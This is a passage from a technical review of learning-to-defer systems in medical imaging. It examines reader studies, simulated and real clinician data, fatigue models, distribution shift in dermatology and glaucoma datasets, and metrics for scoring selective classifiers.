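An accuracy figure also depends on the mix of diagnoses in the test. *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology*, the paper that introduced PanDerm, includes a study in which 41 people diagnosed images from the 2018 ISIC challenge, for which HAM10000 was the training set. Each batch of ten contained three moles, two melanomas and one example of each of the other five diagnoses. Verma and Nalisnick's simulated expert, who is right on 74% of HAM10000, would be right on only 50% of such a batch, because moles make up a smaller share of it. Anyone who uses the overall accuracy from a reader study to set a simulated expert's accuracy on HAM10000 therefore has to correct for the mix first.

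Even a well-matched reader test can underrate clinicians. Han, Moon and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of deep neural networks*, found that attending physicians performed much better than an algorithm in practice, while dermatologists and the algorithm performed comparably in a reader test. In practice the physicians could examine their patients, so a deferral system that sends a remote dermatologist only a photograph gets performance closer to the test result.

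### Are the classifier's hard images hard for people too?

The value of deferral depends on how often the clinician succeeds where the classifier fails. Suppose a classifier recognises 70 of 100 melanomas and a dermatologist recognises 80. If their errors are unrelated, the dermatologist will recognise 80% of the 30 that the classifier misses, or 24. But if the dermatologist's 20 errors include 12 of those 30, the dermatologist will recognise only 18 of them. The dermatologist recognises 80 melanomas in both cases, but a perfect rejector would bring the combined total to 94 in the first case and 88 in the second.

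Ajabani (2025), in *Enhancing skin lesion classification*, provides some real data on this, using 150 lesion photographs and the recorded answers of 69 medical professionals, mainly dermatologists. The professionals checked each lesion for three warning signs instead of naming a diagnosis, and Ajabani counted two or more signs as an answer of "malignant". Ajabani ranked the images by a neural network's malignancy score and treated the middle half as uncertain.

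The network did much worse on the uncertain half. Its AUC, the chance that a random malignant lesion gets a higher score than a random benign one, was 0.664 there and 0.917 on the other half (0.5 is guessing). People also did worse on the uncertain half, catching a smaller share of the cancers with about the same rate of false alarms. So at least in these data, a clinician who receives the network's uncertain images will miss more cancers than their usual record suggests.

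Still, people did much better than the network on the uncertain half and only slightly worse on the rest, which is the condition under which deferral can help. Ajabani then replaced the network's answers on the uncertain half with those of a randomly chosen reader for each image, averaging over 1,000 repetitions. The network and the combination can run at different thresholds, so the table compares them with the average reader twice, once at a similar rate of false alarms and once at a similar rate of detection.

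| Who decides | Cancers caught, at the readers' false-alarm rate | False alarms, at the readers' detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average reader | 76.5% | 19.6% |
| Network alone | 69.4% | 32.0% |
| Network, with people on the uncertain half | 78.2% | 18.2% |

The combination clearly beats the network at these settings, but it hardly differs from the people. About 45 of the 150 lesions were malignant, so a gain of 1.7 percentage points amounts to less than one extra cancer detected, and the 1.4-point reduction in false alarms amounts to one or two benign lesions. The two gains also come from different thresholds, although the study's abstract reports them together as if a clinic could have both. The better argument for the combination is that people read half as many images with about the same results. Ajabani calls this "minimal human involvement", which overstates the reduction because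 people still read half the images.

The combination's AUC was 0.772, lower than the network's 0.822. Part of the drop may come from how AUC ranks lesions by score. The network gives each lesion a graded score, but a human answer is either 0 or 1. A cancer that a reader misses gets a 0, so it ranks below benign lesions that the network scored at 0.1 or 0.2. Comparing the systems at one threshold, as in the table, seems fairer to the readers.

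The network's score is also somewhat inflated, because Ajabani trained 16 networks and picked one partly for its performance on these same 150 images. Choosing readers at random combines different people into one simulated expert, so the test can show whether people in general help on uncertain images, but not whether a system could learn one dermatologist's particular strengths.

### One radiologist's recorded answers

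Hemmer, Thede and colleagues, in *Learning to Defer with Limited Expert Predictions* (AAAI 2023), trained deferral systems on the answers of one real radiologist. Their data came from a public collection of chest X-rays with labels from individual radiologists, identified only by number, and a reference label from a panel of three. They used only the radiologist with the most labels and only one finding, airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung), which left 2,350 images.

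Hemmer and colleagues wanted to reduce the number of answers each radiologist has to give. They first train a network on the reference labels, so that it learns to summarise X-rays as lists of numbers. A small second model uses those summaries and a handful of the radiologist's answers to predict, for every other X-ray, whether the radiologist would be right. Where it predicts an error, the method fills in a wrong label. An ordinary learning-to-defer method can then train on the real and artificial answers.

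With 12 of the radiologist's answers, six for X-rays with the finding and six for X-rays without it, the systems reached about 99% of the accuracy they had when trained on all of them. They were also more accurate than either the radiologist or the classifier alone. This is better evidence for deferral than any result with a simulated expert, because the radiologist's mistakes were real.

It is less clear that the method learned where those mistakes occur. Hemmer and colleagues measured the predictions of right and wrong with the F0.5 score, a relative of F1 that gives more weight to precision, the share of "right" predictions that are correct. For one version of their method the score was 92.6 with 12 answers and 92.0 with 500. If the radiologist was right on 90% of the X-rays, a model that always predicted "right" would have a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 1, and so

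F0.5 = 1.25 · 0.90 · 1 / (0.25 · 0.90 + 1) = 0.92

The method may therefore have learned little more than that this radiologist is usually right. That can be enough for good deferral, since the system can send the radiologist the X-rays on which the classifier is weak. But methods that match cases to individual clinicians need more, because they rely on clinicians having strengths that a system can detect. Researchers build such strengths into simulated experts.

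The radiologist's accuracy may also be overstated. The data description suggests that the radiologist sat on the panel that set the reference labels, so the radiologist's own opinion would have helped define the right answer.

None of this carries over to the "Liver Tumours" task, because radiologists almost never misname organs.

### What people do when a model hands them a case

The human answers in Ajabani's and Hemmer and colleagues' data were recordings, so these studies can't show whether deferral changes what people decide.

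Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested this with photographs from wildlife cameras. Participants said whether each picture contained an animal, which is hard when the animal is distant or camouflaged. Each person judged 80 pictures that a model had deferred, in four sets of 20. They saw a message that the model had deferred with one set, the model's prediction with another, both with a third, and neither with the fourth.

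People were significantly more accurate when they learned that the model had deferred but didn't see its prediction. The predictions were of little use because Bondi and colleagues had chosen pictures so that the model was wrong on half of them. People may have taken the message about deferral as a warning to look harder. Their accuracy in this experiment was higher than the usual assumption implies.

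The effect was less welcome with clinicians. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 US clinicians written cases of patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure. Such patients may have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or any combination of these, each treated differently. The clinicians treated three patients without AI and then six with it. For three of those six, the AI was wrong about at least one condition or the system had marked a prediction as possibly harmful. One randomly chosen group saw all the predictions, while the other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the marked ones.

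On the conditions with marked predictions, the clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw the AI's prediction. Hiding the prediction reversed part of this decline. But clinicians who saw the deferral message left significantly more conditions untreated than without AI, and the effect was strongest among those who had never used AI in their practice. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreatment may be the more dangerous error in these patients.

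The clinicians had confirmed beforehand that a deferral did not indicate whether the patient had the condition. Some may still have taken a deferral as a sign that nothing was wrong, particularly when the AI gave a confident prediction for another condition on the same screen. The effect might be smaller with a skin-lesion system, which makes one decision per image and so wouldn't show a deferral beside a prediction. The clinicians also always saw the cases without AI first, so tiredness or boredom could explain some of the change from the baseline.

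The two experiments had conflicting results on whether a deferral message helps, plausibly because their tasks differ. Looking longer at a photograph may reveal a hidden animal, but a clinician who looks longer at ambiguous test results may still not know what to do. A difficult skin lesion could resemble either task. If extra attention reveals an irregular border, the message helps. If the lesion is simply ambiguous, the message could push a dermatologist towards "benign" or "malignant", and an experiment on lung disease can't show which.

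Showing the classifier's answer with the deferred case is probably not the solution, because deferred images are the ones the classifier is most likely to get wrong. In *Human-computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020), Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues found that good AI support helped clinicians, particularly less experienced ones, but that faulty AI could mislead all of them, including experts.

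### A day of nothing but hard cases

A reading test usually mixes easy lesions with hard ones. A good deferral system would send a dermatologist mostly hard ones, which may affect their performance beyond the difficulty of each lesion. The user study in *Too Much of the Same* suggests that an unbalanced set of deferred cases can lower people's accuracy. A dermatologist who no longer sees ordinary moles also loses a point of comparison and may tire sooner.

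A clinic could also send the dermatologist some images that the classifier would have kept. Adding one for every four deferred images would give the dermatologist 25% more images to read. The clinic would learn how often the classifier is wrong on the images it keeps, which nobody would otherwise check. The dermatologist also couldn't assume that every image was too hard for the classifier.

Researchers have begun to model one part of the problem, tiredness. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, point out that other deferral methods assume that a human performs equally well all day. They cite a report of a radiologist who made a serious misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in one day, more than three times the usual 50. One incident can't show how accuracy changes with workload, but it explains why they think the assumption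 is unsafe.

Their method, FALCON, keeps count of the cases the human has already decided in a session. Write ρ for that count. Accuracy first rises from a starting level w₀ to a peak w_peak, which it reaches after ρ_peak cases:

w(ρ) = w₀ + (w_peak − w₀) · (ρ / ρ_peak)²

After that it declines towards a floor w_base, with the steepest fall around case ρ_mid:

w(ρ) = w_base + (w_peak − w_base) / (1 + exp(k · (ρ − ρ_mid)))

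The constant k sets how sharply accuracy declines. With one of the example settings and a session of 100 cases, the simulated human starts at 90% accuracy, is almost always correct around the fifth case, and falls to 85% by the 38th and 73% by the 60th.

Each deferral now brings the human closer to the decline, so the best rule can no longer treat each image separately. It may be better to let the classifier take a moderately hard case so that the human is still fresh for a very hard one. FALCON learns such a rule by reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. The training rewards each right answer and penalizes the rule if the human's share of cases goes outside set limits.

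Zhang and colleagues report that FALCON was more accurate than earlier methods at every share of cases left to the AI. They used four image sets, two of them medical (colon tissue and collagen fibres). But the experiments replaced clinicians with programs that followed the fatigue formula, with settings that varied within chosen ranges, and FALCON trained on the same formula. The earlier methods could not track how many cases the human had already handled, so FALCON's higher accuracy is unsurprising.

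These simulated humans are also cruder than the earlier ones in other ways. Their chance of error depends only on the count, not on the image or the diagnosis. The colon and collagen sets include labels from real annotators, but the tests used those labels to establish the right answers and simulated the human's errors. Each case adds exactly one to the count, so FALCON treats a session of 60 deferred lesions as no more tiring for a dermatologist than a session of 60 ordinary ones, although the deferred lesions are surely harder work. The model also leaves out breaks. To make the curve useful in a clinic, someone would have to fit it to times and answers from real reading sessions.

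### Why researchers simulate anyway

The main defence of simulated experts is that researchers know exactly how accurate they are. Verma and colleagues could tell that a system trained with the softmax loss overestimated the accuracy of a randomly guessing expert because they had set the expert to guess. With a real dermatologist, a gap between the system's estimate and the observed accuracy might be due to chance in a small sample. Simulation also lets researchers change one thing at a time, such as making the experts more alike while keeping the same images. They can also test conditions such as extreme fatigue, which would be wrong to impose on people who treat patients.

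Recording real answers also creates a privacy problem. A file of every lesion that a named dermatologist misdiagnosed would interest employers and lawyers, and some clinicians would reasonably refuse to take part. Replacing names with numbers helps, as in the chest X-ray data, but colleagues in a small department could probably still work out who is who.

Simulated experts also differ from real ones in how much data they provide. For the comparison with FALCON, Zhang and colleagues trained the methods that adapt to new experts on 16 newly simulated ones in each pass through the data, more than any hospital could supply. Reader studies have many readers but few images per reader. *What is AI?* describes one, also on images from the 2018 ISIC challenge, in which 511 readers diagnosed batches of 30 images. Each batch has about four lesions per diagnosis, enough to measure the group's performance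 but too few to learn one reader's strengths. Kawahara and Hamarneh (2019), in *Visual Diagnosis of Dermatological Disorders*, list a public benchmark of 157 dermatologists' performance on 100 dermatoscope images, 20 of which show melanomas. If one dermatologist recognised 16 of the 20, their true sensitivity could easily be 18 percentage points higher or lower.

These are good reasons to develop methods on simulated experts, but the experts could still be more like doctors. Researchers could take accuracies and typical confusions from the reader studies, and make the simulated expert worse on images that are hard for the classifier, as Ajabani's readers were. They could also report how far the expert's accuracy on deferred images can fall before deferral stops helping. In Mobiny and colleagues' skin-lesion study, that break-even point was about 66%. The beginners in the JAMA Dermatology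 study averaged 59.1%, though on a harder set of cases.

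## What happens to deferral when patients, equipment or diseases change?

Deferral protects patients from such a change only if the system hands over the cases it now gets wrong. A system can defer more often when its classifier does worse. In a test on eye photographs from three countries, one system deferred 25% of images from the collection its classifier was trained on and 80% from the collection on which the classifier did worst. But a classifier can become less accurate without becoming less confident, and then no doctor checks its mistakes. In a large skin-lesion competition, the entries almost never flagged lesions from diseases missing from their training data, and they classified nearly half of these lesions as cancer.

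### Four changes that can break a deferral system

| Change | Effect on the classifier | Effect on the rejector |
|---|---|---|
| New camera, scanner or stain | Colours and textures no longer mean what they meant in training | It works from the same altered image, so it may keep cases it should defer |
| New patient group | Familiar diseases look different | What it learned about who does better on which cases may no longer hold |
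| New disease frequencies | Its probabilities are too high for some diseases and too low for others | It compares the wrong probabilities, even if it knows the clinician's accuracy on each disease |
| Disease missing from training | Every available answer is wrong | It has no examples of such cases, and defers them only if they happen to look uncertain |

The dangerous result in each case is a confident wrong answer. Suppose a clinic buys a new dermatoscope and photographs a melanoma with it. The classifier gives the lesion a probability of 0.95 of being a mole, 0.04 of being a melanoma and 0.01 of being a benign keratosis. The dermatologist from the earlier example is right on 70% of moles, 80% of melanomas and 60% of benign keratoses, so the system puts the dermatologist's chance of being right at

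0.95 × 0.70 + 0.04 × 0.80 + 0.01 × 0.60 = 0.70

and keeps the image. Since the lesion is a melanoma, the dermatologist's real chance was 0.80 and the classifier's was zero. The classifier's mistake enters the calculation twice, first as its own confidence and then in the estimate of the dermatologist. If the new dermatoscope had made the classifier hesitant instead, with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the dermatologist's estimated chance would have been 0.71 and the system would have deferred.

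Knowing the clinician better doesn't solve this. Strong and colleagues built their rejector to cope with expert shift, and it compares the classifier's outputs with the clinician's record. Even a perfect record can't show that those outputs are confidently wrong, and the record may be out of date if it is based on photographs from the old dermatoscope. Deferring by confidence alone is no safer in principle. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* lists distribution shift among the failure modes of that approach, even when the cases go to an expert.

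### New cameras and new stains

*Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis* (Combalia, Codella and colleagues, 2022) analysed the 2019 ISIC challenge, a public competition in diagnosing skin lesions. The 64 teams trained their models on 25,331 images from HAM10000 and BCN20000. BCN20000 comes from the Hospital Clínic in Barcelona and is closer to everyday clinical photography. The 8,238 test images came from the same two sources and from four other countries.

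The best entry had a balanced accuracy of 82.0% on the HAM10000 test images and 58.8% on the Barcelona ones. Barcelona had supplied training images too, so the drop mainly measures how much harder its images are. The drop might be larger at a hospital that had supplied no training images.

Across all entries, the median was 68% on HAM10000 and 49% on Barcelona's images of diagnoses included in training. Adding Barcelona's images of diseases not included in training lowered it to 42%. Most of that drop comes from averaging in a ninth category with almost no right answers, which would by itself lower 49% to 44%.

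HAM10000 has so few melanomas from Vienna's mole-monitoring system that a network can do well by calling everything from it a mole. The top 25 entries seem to have learned this, as they correctly classified 99% of the system's moles and none of its melanomas. The test set probably contained very few of these melanomas, so missing all of them is less striking than it sounds. Still, a rejector that had learned to defer none of that system's images would have left those melanomas to the network.

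Smaller differences in how a clinic takes photographs also affected accuracy. The top entries recognised 71% of melanomas without pen marks on the skin and 53% of those with them. They misclassified 23% of the pen-marked melanomas as moles. Doctors often draw around a lesion they intend to remove, so a change in that habit could alter a classifier's accuracy even if the clinic kept the same camera.

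The Barcelona blood-cell collection can't be used for this kind of test, because all its images share one stain and one model of analyser. White cells are distinguished largely by the colours of their nuclei and granules, which another laboratory's stain could change. If weak staining hid a basophil's dark granules, the classifier might label the cell a lymphocyte with its usual confidence. The cell would then not be deferred to a haematologist, although one used to that laboratory's smears would probably identify it correctly. An ordinary network's 96% accuracy on BloodMNIST can't be used to estimate how often this would happen.

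### Learned deferral against uncertainty

A learned rejector might pick up patterns specific to its training images, so a measure of uncertainty might carry over better to new ones. Wundram and Baumgartner (2025) tested this idea in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, using 101,442 photographs of the back of the eye. The task was to detect glaucoma, a disease that gradually destroys nerve fibres in the eye and can cause blindness. About 3% of the photographs showed it. The researchers set aside 10% of the photographs for testing, or roughly 10,000, including about 300 cases of glaucoma.

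Two of the seven methods learned when to defer. The one-stage method trains a single network with outputs for "glaucoma", "healthy" and "defer". For an image with true label y, its loss is

L = −α · log p_y − (1 − α) · log(p_y + p_defer)

The first term is small only if the network answers correctly, while the second is also small if it defers, so a larger α leads to less deferral. Changing the deferral rate requires retraining the network with a different α. The two-stage method by Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, described earlier, feeds an ensemble's outputs and uncertainty into a small second network.

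The other five methods put a threshold on uncertainty. The simplest computes it as 1 − 2 · |s − 0.5|, where s is the classifier's probability of glaucoma, so uncertainty is highest when s is one half. The rest produce ten probabilities per image and use their variance as the uncertainty. An ensemble gets them from ten separately trained networks, and dropout gets them by switching off random units. A Bayesian neural network learns a range of plausible values for each weight and draws from it ten times. SWAG also draws from such a range, but estimates it from the values the weights pass through during ordinary training.

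| Method | AUC | Right on glaucoma | Right on healthy eyes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.852 | 49% | 98% |
| Classifier's probability | 0.810 | 53% | 94% |
| SWAG | 0.838 | 71% | 85% |
| Bayesian neural network | 0.799 | 39% | 96% |
| Dropout | 0.827 | 65% | 89% |
| Learned, one-stage | 0.836 | 64% | 85% |
| Learned, two-stage | 0.818 | 44% | 98% |

These figures are for the systems without deferral. Wundram and Baumgartner then measured balanced accuracy on the images each system kept, which should rise as the system defers more. On ordinary test images, it rose for the classifier's probability, SWAG and the Bayesian network, but fell for dropout. For both learned methods, it rose at first and then began to fall, one at a deferral rate of about 15% and the other at about 40%.

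The two-stage method mostly deferred photographs that showed glaucoma, regardless of whether it would have classified them correctly. Deferring this way can send many patients with glaucoma to a doctor without catching the cases the classifier missed. Suppose a classifier recognises 44 of 100 glaucomas and the system defers 40 of those 44. The doctor then confirms 40 cases that the classifier had already found, while the system still clears the 56 it missed.

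Wundram and Baumgartner next added blur and noise to the test images, at five levels each. Blur made little difference to most methods. With noise, only SWAG and the Bayesian network continued to improve as they deferred more. The two-stage method got worse at every deferral rate, which means it was deferring images it would have classified correctly. The one-stage method became erratic and sometimes deferred less when the penalty for deferral was lowered.

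A real change of equipment harmed classification far more than the artificial changes did. None of the models classified acceptably on photographs from Chákṣu, an Indian collection, taken with a device that was absent from the training data. Wundram and Baumgartner therefore saw no point in assessing deferral on these photographs. A rejector could in theory have deferred nearly all of them, but the software would then be of little use to a clinic.

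Uncertainty-based deferral did better in this comparison, but Wundram and Baumgartner acknowledge that they tested only two learned methods on one data set. The learned methods were also trained without a clinician's answers. They learned only where the classifier was weak, which uncertainty is also meant to measure, so the test left out the main advantage of learning to defer. A method trained on ophthalmologists' answers could have learned which photographs they find easy. It might have done better, or it might have failed in the same way under noise.

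The uncertainty-based methods would also be awkward to use. Most of their uncertainty values were close to zero, and a small change in the threshold could make a system defer everything. For the Bayesian network, the useful thresholds differed only in the fourth or fifth decimal place.

The poor result for dropout may come partly from using the variance to measure uncertainty. If all ten passes give a probability of 0.5, the variance is zero and the image counts as certain, although the predicted probabilities of the two classes are equal. Mobiny and colleagues, who found dropout useful on HAM10000, instead used the entropy of the average prediction, which is highest in that case.

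### New groups of patients

The same disease can look different on different patients or parts of the body. In the ISIC challenge, the top 25 entries recognised 84% of moles on the torso but only about a third of those on the head or neck. Combalia and colleagues suggest that sun damage changes how lesions there look. The entries also recognised 71% of melanomas with pigment and 46% of those without, which HAM10000 leaves out. The images had no labels for skin tone, so the challenge could not measure how well classifiers developed mostly on light skin work on dark skin.

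*MPD²-Router* (Zhan, 2026) tested deferral for glaucoma across three national collections. Zhan trained a classifier only on REFUGE, a Chinese collection, and left it unchanged. A separate rejector then chose between the classifier and up to twelve experts, using eight numbers per image. These included the classifier's outputs, the image quality, a score for how unusual the image was, and two measurements of the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye.

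| | China (REFUGE) | India (Chákṣu) | Singapore (ORIGA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test images | 400 | 336 | 163 |
| Accuracy of classifier alone | 88.2% | 73.2% | 49.1% |
| System accuracy | 97.5% | 95.8% | 92.6% |
| Deferral rate | 24.5% | 49.1% | 79.8% |
| Classifier right, of images kept | 99.7% | 98.2% | 100% |

The system deferred more where the classifier was worse, as it should. As a result, a department staffed for the Chinese deferral rate would need more than three times as much ophthalmologist time per patient in Singapore. The perfect score in Singapore also came from only 33 images, so the true error rate could be as high as about 9%.

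However, Zhan trained the rejector, unlike the classifier, on images from all three collections, including 686 from India and 325 from Singapore, so it could learn that the classifier was unreliable on the new populations. This probably explains much of the contrast with Wundram and Baumgartner, who had no training images from Chákṣu and found their models unusable on it. A hospital may be able to fit a rejector to a classifier that performs poorly on its images once it has labelled several hundred of them, but it won't have these labelled images on the first day of use.

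The clinicians' answers are also real only for India, where five ophthalmologists judged the images. For China, Zhan generated answers from seven ophthalmologists' outlines of the optic disc. For Singapore, Zhan copied the experts' answers from similar Chinese and Indian photographs with the same true diagnosis. The copying more or less assumes that ophthalmologists do as well on the Singapore patients as on the Chinese and Indian ones, and four fifths of the Singapore decisions depend on it.

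Deferral raised accuracy but lowered sensitivity. Zhan's reported rates imply that, over the three test sets, the classifier alone missed 9 of 133 glaucomas and raised 211 false alarms, while the system with deferral missed 15 and raised 21. That is a good exchange unless one missed glaucoma is worse than about 32 false alarms. In training, Zhan set the penalty at 2 for a missed glaucoma and 1.5 for a false alarm, a much smaller difference than many clinics would choose. The run in the table was also better than usual, with 96.0% accuracy compared with an average of 94.7% over a separate set of ten runs.

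Some of the missed cases were confident errors, which deferral should catch. In India the system kept 171 images, and the classifier called all of them healthy. The reported accuracy and cost imply that three of these eyes had glaucoma, out of only four that the classifier missed in the whole Indian test set. Zhan also tested a version of Verma and Nalisnick's one-vs-all method, which deferred 87% of the Singapore images. By the same arithmetic, the 21 images it kept included all three glaucomas that the classifier missed in Singapore, so deferral caught none of them.

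### The same diseases at different frequencies

A classifier's probabilities depend partly on how common each disease was in training. If diseases look the same in a new clinic but occur at different rates, one can correct the probabilities by multiplying each by the disease's new frequency, dividing by its frequency in training, and then rescaling them all to add up to 1.

This example uses the same lesion as before and assumes that HAM10000's frequencies apply to the classifier. Melanomas make up 11% of HAM10000's images, moles 67% and benign keratoses 11%. In a hypothetical general clinic the figures are 2%, 85% and 10%, and in a clinic for high-risk patients they are 30%, 50% and 10%.

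| | As in training | General clinic | High-risk clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of melanoma | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| Probability of mole | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.33 |
| Probability of benign keratosis | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Dermatologist's chance of being right | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Decision under the plain error count | Defer | Answer "mole" | Defer |

Without the correction, the system would treat the lesion identically in every clinic. In the general clinic it would defer the lesion unnecessarily, at least if every error counts the same. In the high-risk clinic it would still defer this lesion, but it would estimate the risk of melanoma at half its true value. For a lesion on which the classifier looked more certain, that underestimate could stop the system from deferring a cancer to the dermatologist. The dermatologist's accuracy on each diagnosis stays the same in this example,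 so the rejector makes mistakes only because its probabilities for the diagnoses are wrong.

Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) show in *Answer or Defer?* how large the effect can be in brain MRI. They asked eight vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, whether a scan slice showed a tumour or other gross abnormality. Each model also gave its confidence from 0 to 100. The 3,888 slices came from patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour, and from healthy volunteers. About 70% of the patients' slices had an annotated abnormality.

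One of the models, Gemma-4-12B, correctly classified 62% of the abnormal slices from patients and 70% of the normal ones. If 700 of 1,000 slices were abnormal, it would give 431 correct "yes" (abnormal) answers and 89 wrong ones, so 17% of its "yes" answers would be wrong. If only 100 were abnormal, it would give 62 correct "yes" answers and 268 wrong ones, so 81% would be wrong. Its average confidence was 0.97 for both correct and wrong "yes" answers, and about 0.91 for "no" answers. A deferral threshold between those two values would therefore leave most "yes" answers undeferred, even in a clinic where most of them are wrong.

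Confidence thresholds worked badly even before any change of population. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues used the correct answers to search for thresholds on the patients' slices, but found none, for any of the eight models, that reduced the error rate among the retained answers to 5% or less. At a 10% error rate, Gemma-4-12B could keep 24% of the slices and the others at most 2.5%. The models' confidence scores were also little help in spotting the errors that matter most. Depending on the model, they recognised between 3% and 46% of the smallest abnormalities, with nearly the same average confidence as on the largest.

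Testing on healthy people would have given the opposite impression, because a model that almost always answers "no" does well when nobody is ill. InternVL2.5-8B correctly called 96% of the volunteers' slices normal, so it could have met the 5% target there without deferring any, but it recognised only 42% of the abnormal slices in patients. Qwen2.5-VL-7B met a 20% target on the volunteers, also without deferring any slices, but recognised only 4% of the abnormal slices in patients.

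The patients' images also differed from the volunteers' in having the skull removed, so disease frequency alone doesn't explain the difference between the two groups. The calculation for Gemma-4-12B avoids this problem because it uses only the patients' slices. The correct answers came from outlines of abnormalities drawn on full sets of scans, and some of those abnormalities may not be visible on the single slice that a model received. The models' confidence was self-reported. One of the eight was a medical model, but Sabbaghziarani and colleagues trained none of them for this task. A dedicated classifier's probabilities may separate right from wrong answers better, but they need the same correction when disease frequencies change.

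### Diseases missing from training

Correcting for disease frequencies does not help when a classifier meets a disease it was not trained on. The ISIC challenge included such diseases in its test images and allowed a ninth answer, "not trained". The top 25 entries gave that answer for only 11% of the unfamiliar lesions, the same rate as random guessing among nine answers.

They diagnosed 47% of the unfamiliar lesions as cancer, most often basal cell carcinoma. They labelled another 15% as actinic keratoses and about 27% as one of the benign conditions. Most of the lesions were scars or benign inflammation such as eczema and psoriasis. Many of these are pink, like basal cell carcinomas, which probably explains the confusion. If the clinic accepted the automatic diagnoses, the main harm would be unnecessary biopsies and frightened patients.

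The challenge couldn't measure how often a classifier would call an unfamiliar cancer benign, because none of the five groups in the "not trained" category was a cancer. Merkel cell carcinoma, for example, is a rare and aggressive skin cancer that was not among the trained diagnoses. If a classifier confidently mistook one for a harmless vascular lesion, the system would not defer the case to a dermatologist.

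The teams had tried to prevent this. One used the entropy of the probabilities, much as Mobiny and colleagues did. The best-performing team collected its own pictures of healthy skin, warts and cysts to train a model for the ninth answer, but its entry still flagged only 1.6% of the unfamiliar lesions. These systems date from 2019, and newer ones may well do better. But the problem is general, because a network learns about the diseases shown in the extra training pictures, and the next clinic may see others.

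Deferral could have helped if the entries had handed over the unfamiliar lesions, meaning those that belonged to none of the trained categories. In a comparison on 1,269 of the test images, eighteen dermatologists correctly identified 26% of these lesions as unfamiliar, against 6% for the average entry. Handing over 100 of them would therefore have given about 20 more right answers, but handing over 100 moles would have given about 20 fewer, because the average entry was right on 76% of moles and the dermatologists on 56%. The benefit depends on telling unfamiliar lesions from moles, which the entries could hardly do. The dermatologists would probably do better in a clinic, where they can touch the skin and ask how long the lesion has been there.

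A clinic can limit the harm by choosing which automatic answers to accept without review. Under the NHS arrangement for DERM, a dermatologist sees every lesion that the software calls suspicious. At the challenge's error rates, a dermatologist would therefore see about half of the unfamiliar lesions before any biopsy. About a quarter would be labelled benign, and those patients would still be sent home. This is fine for someone with a scar, but someone with psoriasis would leave without treatment.

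The problem is more dangerous in blood smears. The Barcelona collection has no class for blasts, which can be a sign of leukaemia, so a classifier trained on it must label every blast as another type of cell. If it labelled a blast as a lymphocyte, an uncertainty threshold would defer the cell only if the classifier's confidence in that label was low.

Several changes can happen at once. Suppose a hospital has liver CT software that was developed on patients known to have tumours, and starts using it to check people with cirrhosis, or scarring of the liver. The tumours are now rarer and smaller, the tissue around them looks different, and some nodules may be of kinds absent from the training data. The scans may also come from a different machine. Adjusting the probabilities would account for the rarity of tumours, but the hospital would still need labelled scans from its own cirrhosis patients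 to learn which of the remaining errors the system defers to a radiologist.

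## How should a deferral system be scored on shifted clinical data?

Researchers should score a deferral system at a workload the clinic can staff, with a threshold chosen before the test, and should report missed cancers separately from other errors. Summary scores combine all of this, so a system can improve on them while missing more melanomas. Scoring is also difficult because clinical records rarely show what a clinician would have said about images the system did not defer, or whether a lesion that looked benign was benign.

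### Why one number misleads

An area score such as AURSAC can favour the wrong system if it includes deferral rates that the clinic could never staff.

| Deferral rate | Accuracy of system A | Accuracy of system B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Joining the points with straight lines gives B the larger area, 0.88 against 0.87 for A, but B overtakes A only at a deferral rate of about 0.27. A clinic whose dermatologists can review one lesion in ten should choose A, which averages 0.86 over the deferral rates it could use, against 0.83 for B.

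Accuracy on the images a system keeps can rise even when the system defers none of the cancers that the classifier missed. Suppose 110 of 1,000 lesions are melanomas, and the classifier recognises 80 of them while raising 40 false alarms. Its accuracy is 93.0%. If the system then defers every lesion that the classifier calls melanoma, it keeps 880 lesions and is right on 850, or 96.6%, but the 30 missed melanomas are all among those it keeps. Wundram and Baumgartner also report the share of positive cases deferred, which showed that one system tended to defer glaucomas. In this example that share is 73%, which looks reassuring, so it needs to be reported separately for cancers the classifier found and cancers it missed.

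Because HAM10000 is mostly images of moles, overall accuracy can rise while melanoma detection gets worse. If a new rejector gained three percentage points on moles and lost ten on melanomas, overall accuracy would rise by 0.9 points.

### Counting the errors that nobody checks

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, propose a score based on silent failures, meaning images that the system keeps and gets wrong. At each threshold they divide the silent failures by all images, including the deferred ones, and then average over every possible share of images kept:

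AUGRC = ∫ P(wrong and kept) dc, for the share kept, c, from 0 to 1

The name stands for the area under the generalized risk coverage curve. Lower is better, and the worst possible value is 0.5.

The more common score, AURC, divides by the number of images kept instead, which gives confident errors a very large weight. For example, if a system ranks 20 images from most to least confident and its only error ranks first, the error rate among the kept images is 100% when it keeps one image, 50% when it keeps two, and 5% when it keeps all 20. The average over all 20 cutoffs is 0.18. If the error ranks tenth, the average is 0.04. A clinic that keeps 15 of the images has one unchecked error in both cases. AUGRC gives 0.05 for the first case and 0.03 for the second.

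The choice of score changes which method ranks best. Traub and colleagues compared 13 ways of measuring confidence on six data sets, and the top three depended on the score in five of them. In one case, AURC gave a better score to a method that was less accurate and worse at ranking its own errors. The better method scored worse because it made a few confident errors on images that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. This could easily happen on HAM10000, where almost half the labels don't come from pathology.

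AUGRC also has a simple relation to two familiar quantities. Let a be the classifier's accuracy, and let q be the chance that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one. Then

AUGRC = (1 − q) · a · (1 − a) + ½ · (1 − a)²

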